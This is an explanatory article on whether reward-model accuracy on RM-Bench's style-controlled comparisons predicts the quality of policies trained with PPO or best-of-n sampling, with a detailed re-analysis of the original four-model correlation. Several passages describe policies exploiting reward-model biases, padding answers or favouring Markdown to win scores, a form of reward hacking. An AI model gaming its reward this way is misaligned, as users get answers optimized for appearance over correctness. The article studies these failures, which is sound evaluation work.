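# Does reward model accuracy on style-controlled comparisons predict the quality of the trained policy?

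## What style-controlled accuracy measures and what it is meant to predict

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt, and a higher score should mean a better answer. Developers of language models use reward models to judge qualities that no simple rule can check, such as whether an explanation of inflation is clear and accurate. They then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers.

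Many reward models give higher scores to long answers, or to answers with headings and bullet points, even when the content is wrong. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to measure how often a reward model picks the correct answer when the wrong one has the more attractive style. They argue that it predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model better than the older and more widely used RewardBench does.

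### Learning a score from preferences

Nobody can write down the true score of an answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. A person, or a strong language model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the preferred answers tend to score above the rejected ones. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, and minimizes this loss over all the pairs:

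$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The function σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the first answer wins, so a gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the preferred answer and large when it assigns a high probability to the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap, so a single score, such as 4.5, can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

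The formula also doesn't account for why an answer won, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany winning, including length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite counts by Singhal and colleagues showing that the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. Some of that preference is presumably deserved, since fuller answers are often better. But reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

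### Two uses for the score: best-of-n sampling and PPO

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt (say 16), the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The reward model can only choose among answers the policy would have generated anyway, so if all 16 are wrong, the user sees a wrong answer. If scores rise with length, at worst the user sees the longest of the 16.

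Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself through reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error from a reward. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. PPO estimates how much better or worse each answer did than expected for its prompt, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-than-expected answers more likely. It limits the size of each update so that one batch can't move the policy too far (hence "proximal"), and developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

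After many rounds of training, the policy may write answers that the original policy would almost never have produced. A small bonus for length can then do much more harm than under best-of-n sampling, because the policy can learn to always write long answers. The same reward model scores different answers in the two settings, so evidence from one may not apply to the other.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

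A benchmark for reward models is a fixed list of prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher. In RM-Bench, both answers usually come from the same language model, GPT-4o.

Liu, Yao and colleagues produced the wrong answers differently in each domain. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o answer a question about the world, then used a long prompt with many examples to make it insert a factual error into the answer. Human annotators checked both versions. For math and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one right and one wrong, using known solutions and unit tests to tell them apart. Some of the safety prompts only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong answer to these is a needless refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, the refusal is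 correct, and the wrong answer is a harmful reply written by an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has 129 chat prompts, 441 safety prompts, 529 math prompts and 228 code prompts.

GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. To control for style, the researchers had it remove the Markdown to get a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that version to get a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine pairings per prompt and 11,943 comparisons in all.

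One example in the paper uses a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly described the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised the score to 4.66. Best-of-n sampling over these three answers would return the longest one, even though it contains the error.

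RM-Bench collects such results in a 3×3 matrix. The rows give the style of the correct answer and the columns the style of the wrong one. Here is the matrix for an imaginary reward model, with the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer wins:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70 | 45 | 35 |
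| Detailed | 88 | 72 | 52 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 95 | 84 | 74 |

Normal accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style: (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72. Easy accuracy is the mean of the lower triangle, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style: (88 + 95 + 84) / 3 = 89. Hard accuracy is the mean of the upper triangle, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style: (45 + 35 + 52) / 3 = 44. The mean of all nine cells is 68.3.

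We can treat the score gap in each pair as the sum of two parts, though real reward models may not separate this cleanly. Let c be the credit that the reward model gives for being correct, and s the bonus that it gives for the more elaborate style. The correct answer wins a normal comparison if c is above zero, and a hard comparison only if c is larger than s. In the cat example, c is 0.01 and s is 0.19, so the reward model passes the normal comparison by 0.01 and fails the hard one. Accuracy ignores these margins, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5.

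On this account, hard accuracy can rise either because the reward model gets better at spotting errors or because its bonus for style shrinks. The bonus can even turn negative, which makes hard accuracy higher than easy accuracy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested as a reward model, scored 69.4% on hard comparisons and 57.5% on easy ones. Its hard accuracy was the highest of the 20 models in their main table, but at least part of it seems to come from a bias toward plain answers.

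The style contrast also varies considerably by domain. In chat, the average correct concise answer has 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average wrong answer with Markdown has 489. In code, the averages are 503 and 658, so the length difference in a "hard" comparison is much smaller. Normal accuracy is not entirely free of length effects either, because in chat the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones. Chat is also the smallest domain, with 129 prompts. At accuracy near 50%, hard accuracy on chat has a standard error of 2.5 to 4.4 points, depending on how strongly the results of the three hard comparisons for each prompt are correlated.

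Most papers quote the RM-Bench average as their headline figure, but it can hide changes in accuracy on the hard comparisons. In *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), a new scoring architecture raised the average of a small reward model, built on Phi-3.5-mini, from 58.0 to 59.8. Its hard accuracy fell from 34.7 to 21.1, but a jump in easy accuracy offset this loss. The average also gives the four domains equal weight, which favors reward models that do well on safety. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in 2024, averaged 70.1, but would have averaged 61.5 without its 95.7 on safety.

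### Scores in 2024 and since

That 2024 leader had 89.0 easy, 74.7 normal and 46.6 hard. A coin toss gets 50 on all of them. Of the 20 reward models in the table by Liu, Yao and colleagues, 13 fell below 50 on the hard comparisons, which means that style outweighed correctness more often than not. The leader's hard accuracy was only 28.4 in math and 30.7 in code. (The paper's abstract describes 46.6% as an average performance, but it is this one model's hard accuracy.)

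These figures are out of date. The highest hard accuracy found in a search of papers from 2025 and 2026 is 93.5, reported by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million good ones, using human annotators and language models guided by the human labels. The model that scored 93.5 is an experimental 8-billion-parameter version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The standard version scored 86.5. Good data can't fully explain these scores, since a Qwen3 model of about the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 70.1.

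General-purpose language models have also improved as judges. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, reports a hard accuracy of 80.9% for Qwen3.6-27B when prompted to judge helpfulness, compared with 67.9% for the far larger and older Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-27B's easy accuracy is 85.4%, so style makes little difference to its judgments.

| Reward model or judge | Source | Easy | Normal | Hard |
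|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu, Yao and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | *Apertus 1.5* | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.9 |
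| Qwen3.6-27B as judge | *Apertus 1.5* | 85.4 | 83.7 | 80.9 |

Other recent papers give only the average. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.8 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. The average is the mean of the easy, normal and hard figures, and none of them can exceed 100, so Gemini-3-Flash's hard accuracy must be at least 81.4. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a judge model a structured set of evaluation criteria, averages 91.5 with Qwen3.5-27B.

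The best model has 6.5 points left to gain on the hard comparisons, down from 53.4 for the 2024 leader, and faulty labels may account for some of that gap. Most reward models are much further from perfect accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), which writes out its reasoning before some verdicts, scores 70.7 on the hard comparisons. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their 8-billion-parameter model, which averages 76.1 on RM-Bench, as the best open reward model, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2.

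Smaller projects with ordinary preference data still get results typical of 2024. The reward models that Miao and colleagues trained on about 40,000 human-labeled pairs score between 21 and 44 on hard comparisons and between 79 and 94 on easy ones. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on preference data that the Skywork team released in 2024, and it averaged 42.4 on hard comparisons over five runs.

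High hard accuracy also does not show that a reward model is free of bias in general, because RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly favored code without any explanation, a bias their benchmark does not test for. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) examined 12 kinds of bias and found the standard Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B highly susceptible to several of them.

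### The contrast with RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this type. Its roughly 3,000 pairs cover chat, harder chat prompts, safety and reasoning. It uses the same basic test as RM-Bench, but its pairs have a different origin. The better answer often came from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, because that is an easy way to get pairs with a clear winner.

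Answers from strong and weak models differ in many ways at once, so a reward model can rank such a pair correctly based on the stronger model's polished style, without detecting any error in the weaker model's answer. In use, a reward model rarely has to rank such pairs. Best-of-n sampling and PPO both use it to compare answers from a single policy, so pairs from a single model seem closer to how it is used.

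RewardBench partly tests whether style misleads a reward model. Its harder chat set includes adversarial pairs from an earlier benchmark, LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks good on the surface but departs from the instruction. Starling-RM-34B scored 91.0% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and 31.3% on one of the adversarial sets. But these pairs are a small part of RewardBench, so a reward model can do badly on style and still get an excellent total. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has a score of 95.0 on RewardBench and a hard accuracy of 45.5 on RM-Bench.

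By 2025 the best total scores on RewardBench were close together near the maximum. The blog post *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) estimates that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct. If so, a model that scores above 95% is partly learning the labeling mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, uses four answers per prompt instead of two.

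### Why accuracy should predict anything

Developers measure how well reward models rank fixed pairs because they want to know which one will give them the best policy. The direct way to find out is to train a policy with each candidate and test the results, but that takes a lot of compute. A PPO run has to generate and score many answers while keeping several large models in memory, and developers often need to repeat it with different settings before they can trust the outcome. RM-Bench only requires scoring 7,962 existing answers, six per prompt, with no training.

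Teams use style-controlled accuracy to make decisions. *Apertus 1.5* compared three candidate judges on RM-Bench and two other benchmarks to choose one that would supply preferences for further training. It chose Qwen3.6-27B for its scores and lower cost, and that model's largest advantage over the much bigger Qwen3-235B was in hard accuracy. If hard accuracy is a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality, it should have had little influence on the choice.

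The argument for hard accuracy in particular is that optimization will exploit whatever the reward model scores too highly. If it rewards style more than correctness, the policy should drift toward style. It is less certain that this drift would hurt downstream performance, meaning how well the policy does on separate tests, because a policy that pads its answers may be tiresome to read but still correct. A benchmark could therefore predict how wordy the trained policy is without predicting how accurate it is, or the reverse. Another limitation is that RM-Bench consists of GPT-4o's answers, and the researchers planted some of the errors in them, while a reward model in use has to catch the mistakes its own policy makes.

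Researchers usually test such predictions with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely policy quality follows a straight line when plotted against the benchmark score. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on how closely the benchmark's ranking of the reward models matches the ranking of their policies by quality. Either coefficient can be high by chance when there are few models. Four reward models have only 24 possible orders, so a benchmark that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 24.

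## The original correlation, drawn from four reward models

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared RM-Bench with the results of PPO for four reward models. Their comparisons bear on two separate claims. One is that a reward model with high hard accuracy leads to a policy that depends less on style. The other is that it leads to a more capable policy, as measured by tests of math, code and safety. The evidence on capability is a correlation of 0.55 with a p-value of 0.07. RewardBench managed 0.21, with a p-value of 0.51. (The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero by chance when there is no real relationship.)

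Liu, Yao and colleagues write in their abstract that RM-Bench "strongly correlates with policy model performance". In the body of the paper, they call the same result "a moderate positive correlation trending toward significance", which is a fairer description. The abstract still had the stronger wording when they presented the work at ICLR 2025.

An appendix on limitations is also more cautious than the abstract. In it, the authors warn that the correlation may not hold for policies with a different base model, training algorithm or hyperparameters. They add that the reward model is only one of the factors that determine the outcome of this stage of training.

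### The Tulu 2.5 reward models

The four reward models and their policies come from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an earlier study by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) of which parts of preference training matter most. They started from Tulu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to imitate example answers. From this model they trained a reward model on each of five preference datasets, then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. The resulting family is called Tulu 2.5.

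Liu, Yao and colleagues used four of the five datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. In the Stack Exchange dataset, votes on a question-and-answer site determined which answer won. In Chatbot Arena 2023, volunteers compared two chatbots, and in Nectar, a language model ranked the answers. A language model also judged the answers in the fifth dataset, UltraFeedback, but it rated several aspects of each answer separately.

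These reward models are all matched to their policies. Each shares a starting model with its policy, and Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the reward model's training dataset. So the results don't show whether RM-Bench accuracy predicts policy quality when a developer downloads a reward model and applies it to an unrelated policy.

The shared starting model makes the comparison fairly clean, but less clean than Liu, Yao and colleagues suggest. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465, not the 60,000 that Liu, Yao and colleagues report for every dataset. With 64 prompts per batch and one pass over the data, the Chatbot Arena policy went through about 320 rounds of PPO, while the others went through about 950. Each policy also trained on different prompts, so a gap between two policies may come from the prompts or the length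 of training as well as from the reward model.

### Style bias in the trained policy

To measure style bias, Liu, Yao and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests on which a judge model compares the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The benchmark has an ordinary score and a style-controlled one, which corrects statistically for length and Markdown. The researchers define a policy's style-control score as the relative change between the two:

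$$\text{style-control score} = \frac{\text{score with style control} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{ordinary score}}$$

A policy that drops from 20 to 18 has a style-control score of −0.10, while one that stays at 20 scores zero because style did not contribute to its result. The four policies score between roughly −0.12 and zero.

The style-control score rises with the reward model's hard accuracy on chat. The authors call the improvement significant but give no coefficient or test for it. A bigger problem is that one reward model is far from the other three. The HH-RLHF reward model has a hard accuracy of 52.8% on chat, while the others have 20.2% (Stack Exchange), 15.9% (Nectar) and 12.6% (Chatbot Arena). Each of the three low figures has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, so their order is uncertain. The chart therefore mostly compares HH-RLHF with the other three datasets, and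 HH-RLHF could differ from them in many ways that affect how its policy writes.

Another test, in an appendix, uses AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval's length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if length had no influence. The researchers used the relative change in win rate between the two versions as a length-control score. They compared this score with the reward model's accuracy on one cell of RM-Bench's 3×3 matrix, where a concise correct answer is paired with a detailed wrong one in plain text. The policy's score again rises with the reward model's accuracy.

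This adds less than it seems to, because it uses the same four policies. RM-Bench also takes its chat prompts from AlpacaEval, so the reward models and policies are tested on overlapping prompts. Relative change is an unreliable measure for policies this weak. Ivison and colleagues report that Tulu 2 13B wins only 5.0% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. At that level, a change of half a percentage point moves the length-control score by 0.10.

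Still, the results in both charts go in the direction that theory predicts, so the claim about style bias is plausible, even though the data only compare one unusual dataset with three others.

A less style-biased policy is not necessarily a better one, though. The paper's capability test covers math, code and safety but leaves out chat, where style varies most. For chat, we can use the policy scores that Ivison and colleagues published. Their instruction-following score combines AlpacaEval with a test of precise instructions, such as a minimum word count. The Chatbot Arena policy scored highest, at 49.7, although its reward model had the lowest hard accuracy on chat. The HH-RLHF policy scored lowest, at 47.0. Across the four reward models, the correlation between hard accuracy on chat and instruction following is −0.59. The score includes the original AlpacaEval, which does not correct for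 length, so padded answers may have helped. The correlation with truthfulness, which is perhaps a closer match to RM-Bench's planted factual errors, is 0.19.

Neither coefficient is much evidence of a relationship. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, a sample of four points is equally likely to give any value of r between −1 and 1. The p-value for four points is therefore 1 − |r|, so |r| has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% threshold. The same rule applies to the two charts on style.

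### Twelve points on math, code and safety

To test capability, Liu, Yao and colleagues pooled three domains: math, code and safety. For math they used GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and Big-Bench Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. For code they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which test short Python programs. For safety they used ToxiGen, which checks whether a policy writes toxic text, and XSTest, which checks whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar.

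Each reward model contributes one point per domain. Its policy's score is the relative change from the starting model, Tulu 2 13B. Its RM-Bench score is standardized by subtracting the mean of the reward models' scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

The RM-Bench score is hard accuracy for math and safety, but normal accuracy for code. RM-Bench argues that correctness is crucial in math and safety, where answers come in varied styles, but that language models write code in a consistent style because so much of the code they learn from is in Markdown. If a policy's answers all look alike, a reward model's bias toward certain styles will rarely affect which one it scores highest. The argument is reasonable, and RM-Bench's own code answers differ less in length than its chat answers. But the paper doesn't report the correlation with hard accuracy for all three domains, so readers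 can't see how much it depends on this choice.

The tables in the two papers contain all the data needed to rebuild the chart. In the table below, accuracies are percentages from Liu, Yao and colleagues, and the changes are calculated from the policy scores in Ivison and colleagues. UltraFeedback was not part of the original test.

| Dataset of the reward model | Math: hard accuracy | Change in policy | Code: normal accuracy | Change in policy | Safety: hard accuracy | Change in policy |
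|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 36.0 | +1.7% | 50.7 | +1.8% | 66.1 | +1.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 15.9 | 0.0% | 53.7 | +2.9% | 36.8 | +0.9% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 13.9 | +2.9% | 50.6 | +2.9% | 19.9 | −13.5% |
| Nectar | 63.6 | +7.1% | 49.1 | +1.1% | 46.8 | +0.9% |
| *UltraFeedback (left out)* | 56.3 | +8.8% | 52.6 | +5.8% | 24.7 | 0.0% |

The first four rows give r = 0.55 and p = 0.065, which agrees with the published result. Neither paper reports the calculations below, which use these points or the published coefficients.

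### What a sample of this size can establish

The published p-values also reveal the sample size. The usual test of a correlation converts r into a t statistic with n − 2 degrees of freedom:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With n = 12, a correlation of 0.55 gives t = 2.08 and p = 0.06 to 0.07, depending on how r was rounded. A correlation of 0.21 gives t = 0.68 and p = 0.51. No other sample size fits both published pairs of r and p, so the p-values were calculated by treating the 12 points as separate observations.

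Suppose for now that they are. A 95% confidence interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or one third here. For RM-Bench, z is 0.618. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.85. For RewardBench, the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.70. The true correlation for RM-Bench could be close to zero or very strong, and the two intervals mostly overlap.

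Showing that RM-Bench's correlation is higher than RewardBench's requires a test of the difference between them. It isn't enough that RM-Bench's is nearly significant and RewardBench's is far from significant. If the two correlations came from separate samples, the difference in z would be 0.405 with a standard error of 0.471, and p would be 0.39.

Both correlations use the same 12 policy results, so an odd result for one policy affects both. A paired test, such as Williams's test for two correlations that share a variable, accounts for this and can be much more sensitive. It requires the correlation between the two benchmarks' own scores over the 12 points, which the paper doesn't give. If the benchmarks' scores are uncorrelated, p is about 0.4. If they correlate at 0.5, p falls to 0.25, and at 0.8 it reaches 0.06. RM-Bench's advantage over RewardBench could therefore be close to significant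 or far from it.

All of this overstates the evidence, because the 12 points are not independent. They come from only four pairs of reward model and policy, each measured on math, code and safety. A bad PPO run could lower a policy's scores in all three domains, and a dataset that is good or bad overall will affect all three as well. Running more tests on the same four policies makes each measurement more precise but provides no information about a fifth policy.

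The effective sample size is between 4 and 12, depending on how strongly the domains are correlated. With a sample size of 4, the standard error of z is 1, and the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from −0.87 to 0.99, which rules out almost no possible values.

How many reward models would be enough? For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.55 at the 5% threshold, the standard approximation is

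$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.618}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 24$$

These points must be independent, so a study needs about 24 reward models, each with its own policy. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.55 from one of 0.21 takes about 99 points per benchmark if the samples are separate, though a paired design could need fewer. The computing time explains why nobody had run even the 24-model study in 2024. Ivison and colleagues needed three days on a 256-size pod of TPU v3 chips for one PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, so 24 such runs would take 72 days on the same pod. A later comparison that ran PPO with 17 reward models also fell short of 24.

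### Two points behind most of the correlation

The correlation of 0.55 over 12 points comes mostly from two extreme values rather than a steady trend. The Chatbot Arena policy's result on safety and the Nectar policy's result on math together account for about 95% of the covariance between the benchmark scores and the policy results. The correlation falls to 0.50 without the safety point, 0.44 without the math point, and 0.20 with both removed.

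The two points have different explanations. The Chatbot Arena policy's safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4, by far the largest change in the table. Its reward model is poor at safety. When a prompt is harmful and the harmful reply has the more elaborate style, it scores the refusal higher only 8.3% of the time. Its accuracy is still only 45.5% when both answers have the same style, so this reward model would have encouraged harmful replies even without the effect of style.

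Ivison and colleagues trace the problem to the data, since Chatbot Arena's volunteers seem to prefer the more toxic answers. They also trained a policy on the same preferences with DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses no separate reward model, and its safety score fell even further, to 67.3. RM-Bench usefully detected a real defect here, but style control wasn't necessary to find it. Normal accuracy on safety correlates with the policies' safety scores at 0.86, compared with 0.79 for hard accuracy.

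Nectar's reward model has the highest hard accuracy on math of the four, at 63.6%, and its policy made the largest gain. This is weak support for RM-Bench, because the reward model got its high hard accuracy by scoring plain answers higher, whether or not they were right. Its normal accuracy, measured on pairs of math answers with the same style, is 47.8%, no better than chance. Its easy accuracy, measured on pairs where the wrong answer is the plainer one, is 32.1%. In the terms of the earlier decomposition, its credit for correctness is about zero and its bonus for style is negative.

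Such a reward model may lead to better math because discouraging decoration helps a policy to reason or to finish cleanly. Ivison and colleagues mark GSM8K by treating the last number in an answer as the final result, so a policy that stops when it has the answer might score better than one that adds closing remarks. This is speculation, and the Nectar policy may instead have benefited from its prompts. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that reward models with high hard accuracy help because they are good at spotting errors. With normal accuracy in place of hard accuracy, the correlation on math turns negative, at −0.65.

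### How the choice of accuracy measure changes the result

Code contributes only about 7% of the covariance. The four reward models' normal accuracies on code are all close to chance, between 49.1% and 53.7%, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The policies' coding scores differ by only 0.8 points. The correlation on code is 0.74 with normal accuracy and −0.99 with hard accuracy, and by the rule for four points, −0.99 would be significant on its own. But the policies differ so little on code that neither correlation is likely to be good evidence of how accuracy relates to policy quality.

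The pooled correlation depends on the measure too:

| RM-Bench measure | Pooled correlation over the 12 points |
|---|---|
| Hard for math and safety, normal for code (as published) | 0.55 |
| Hard for all three domains | 0.45 |
| Normal for all three domains | 0.30 |

There are eight ways to assign hard or normal accuracy to three domains, and they give correlations from 0.18 to 0.58. The published version is the second highest. The authors had a reason for their choice and did not use the highest version, so this does not prove cherry-picking. Hard accuracy also gives higher correlations than normal accuracy overall. But the paper describes no similar choice of measures for RewardBench, and six of the eight versions of RM-Bench exceed RewardBench's correlation of 0.21.

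The four versions that use hard accuracy for math all reach at least 0.45, while the four that use normal accuracy for math reach at most 0.30. So the advantage of style-controlled comparisons in this test depends almost entirely on math, and the math result depends heavily on Nectar.

Liu, Yao and colleagues standardized the reward models' accuracies within each domain but not the changes in the policies, so safety, which has the widest range of changes, counts most. Standardizing both would have raised RM-Bench's published correlation from 0.55 to 0.79. With hard accuracy for all three domains, though, standardizing both would have lowered the correlation from 0.45 to 0.21, because code would then count as much as safety. An analysis with so few reward models is bound to be this sensitive to such choices.

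### The reward model left out

UltraFeedback would have been the obvious fifth dataset. Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model and a PPO policy on it in the same way and at the same size as for the other four, and Liu, Yao and colleagues ran that reward model on RM-Bench. The reward model averaged 47.8 there, the lowest of all the models they list. It is also the one that strongly favored code without explanation. Yet the UltraFeedback policy had the best average in the original comparison, 62.2 over all the tests, compared with 58.7 for Nectar and 55.9 for Chatbot Arena.

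Adding it to the pooled test hardly changes the correlation, which is 0.52 over 15 points. On math, the UltraFeedback reward model resembles Nectar's, with a hard accuracy of 56.3%, a normal accuracy of 45.8% and a policy that gained 8.8%. The math pattern therefore appears in two datasets, which makes it a little harder to dismiss. The safety result points the other way, because hard accuracy was only 24.7% but the policy was exactly as safe as before.

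Omitting UltraFeedback matters much more for the RM-Bench average than for overall hard accuracy. The RM-Bench average's correlation with the policy's average over all of Ivison and colleagues' tests is 0.43 across the original four reward models, but −0.57 with UltraFeedback included. The correlation for overall hard accuracy falls less, from 0.88 to 0.55. Neither five-model correlation is close to significant, but they suggest that the two measures should not be treated as interchangeable. A developer who picked the reward model with the best RM-Bench average would have chosen HH-RLHF, whose policy scored 4.3 points lower than UltraFeedback's.

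### Best-of-n sampling and a second set of four

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, with Tulu 2 13B as the unchanged policy. They measured how much accuracy improved on HumanEval (code) and MATH (competition problems) over greedy decoding, in which the model produces a single answer by always choosing the most likely next token. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger improvements. They describe this trend in the appendix without giving a coefficient or the number of answers drawn per prompt.

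The prompts again overlap with RM-Bench, which takes its math prompts from MATH and its code prompts from a version of HumanEval. Here the tasks are also nearly the same. Both test whether a reward model can pick the right answer to a MATH problem, from a pair written by GPT-4o in RM-Bench and from several written by Tulu 2 in best-of-n. A strong relationship would therefore be unsurprising, and it might be weaker on other kinds of problems.

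Ivison and colleagues provide a better comparison between best-of-n and PPO, from an experiment on whether improved reward models lead to improved policies. They trained reward models at two sizes, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of datasets. Then they used each one both to choose the best of 16 answers and to run PPO on the same UltraFeedback prompts. Because the prompts don't vary, this design avoids the main weakness of the comparison between datasets. (The 70-billion-parameter reward models did have a lower penalty for drifting from the starting policy.) Liu, Yao and colleagues later ran all four on RM-Bench, so the results line up:

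| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench hard | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 63.0 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tests, so only the differences within a column are comparable. Under best-of-16, the three improved reward models all beat the small UltraFeedback one, by up to 4.2 points. After PPO, only one of the three did, by 0.6 points, and much of that came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Ivison and colleagues were surprised by how little the reward models' improvements carried over, and concluded that the choice of preference data and training algorithm mattered more than the quality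 of the reward model.

The correlations differ just as sharply between the two uses. The RM-Bench average correlates with the best-of-16 results at 0.91, hard accuracy at 0.73 and RewardBench at 0.51. The corresponding correlations with the PPO results are 0.02, −0.37 and −0.35. The reward model with the highest hard accuracy produced the second-worst PPO policy, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) also reports that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimized policies.

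There are again only four points, so even a correlation of 0.91 has a p-value of 0.09. The PPO figures are especially unreliable because the policies' averages span only 1.2 points. Ivison and colleagues list the same UltraFeedback setup with an average of 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another, which suggests that repeating a run can shift the average by half a point. Repeating each PPO run a few times would show whether the four policies differ at all. If they don't, no benchmark could rank them, and a fair test of RM-Bench would need reward models that produce more clearly different policies.

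## A larger comparison with best-of-n sampling and PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward model accuracy with policy performance on a much larger scale, using 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling and 17 for PPO. Accuracy on the benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. For PPO, it separated the very bad reward models from the others but could not be used to rank the others, and the highest-scoring reward models led to some of the worst policies.

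They also ran the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, so their data allow a second test of the claim by Liu, Yao and colleagues, whose correlation of 0.55 came from four reward models. Excluding three deliberately bad reward models, the RM-Bench average correlates with policy quality after PPO at −0.72 over the remaining 14. The correlation over all 17 is 0.85, but it is positive only because of those three models.

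### One correct answer out of four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Four cover factual accuracy, math, safety and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The fifth, Focus, tests whether a reward model detects when an answer has drifted from the question. The sixth, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

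In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domains. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. The researchers checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models to rule out overlap, whereas RM-Bench's prompts overlap with several such tests.

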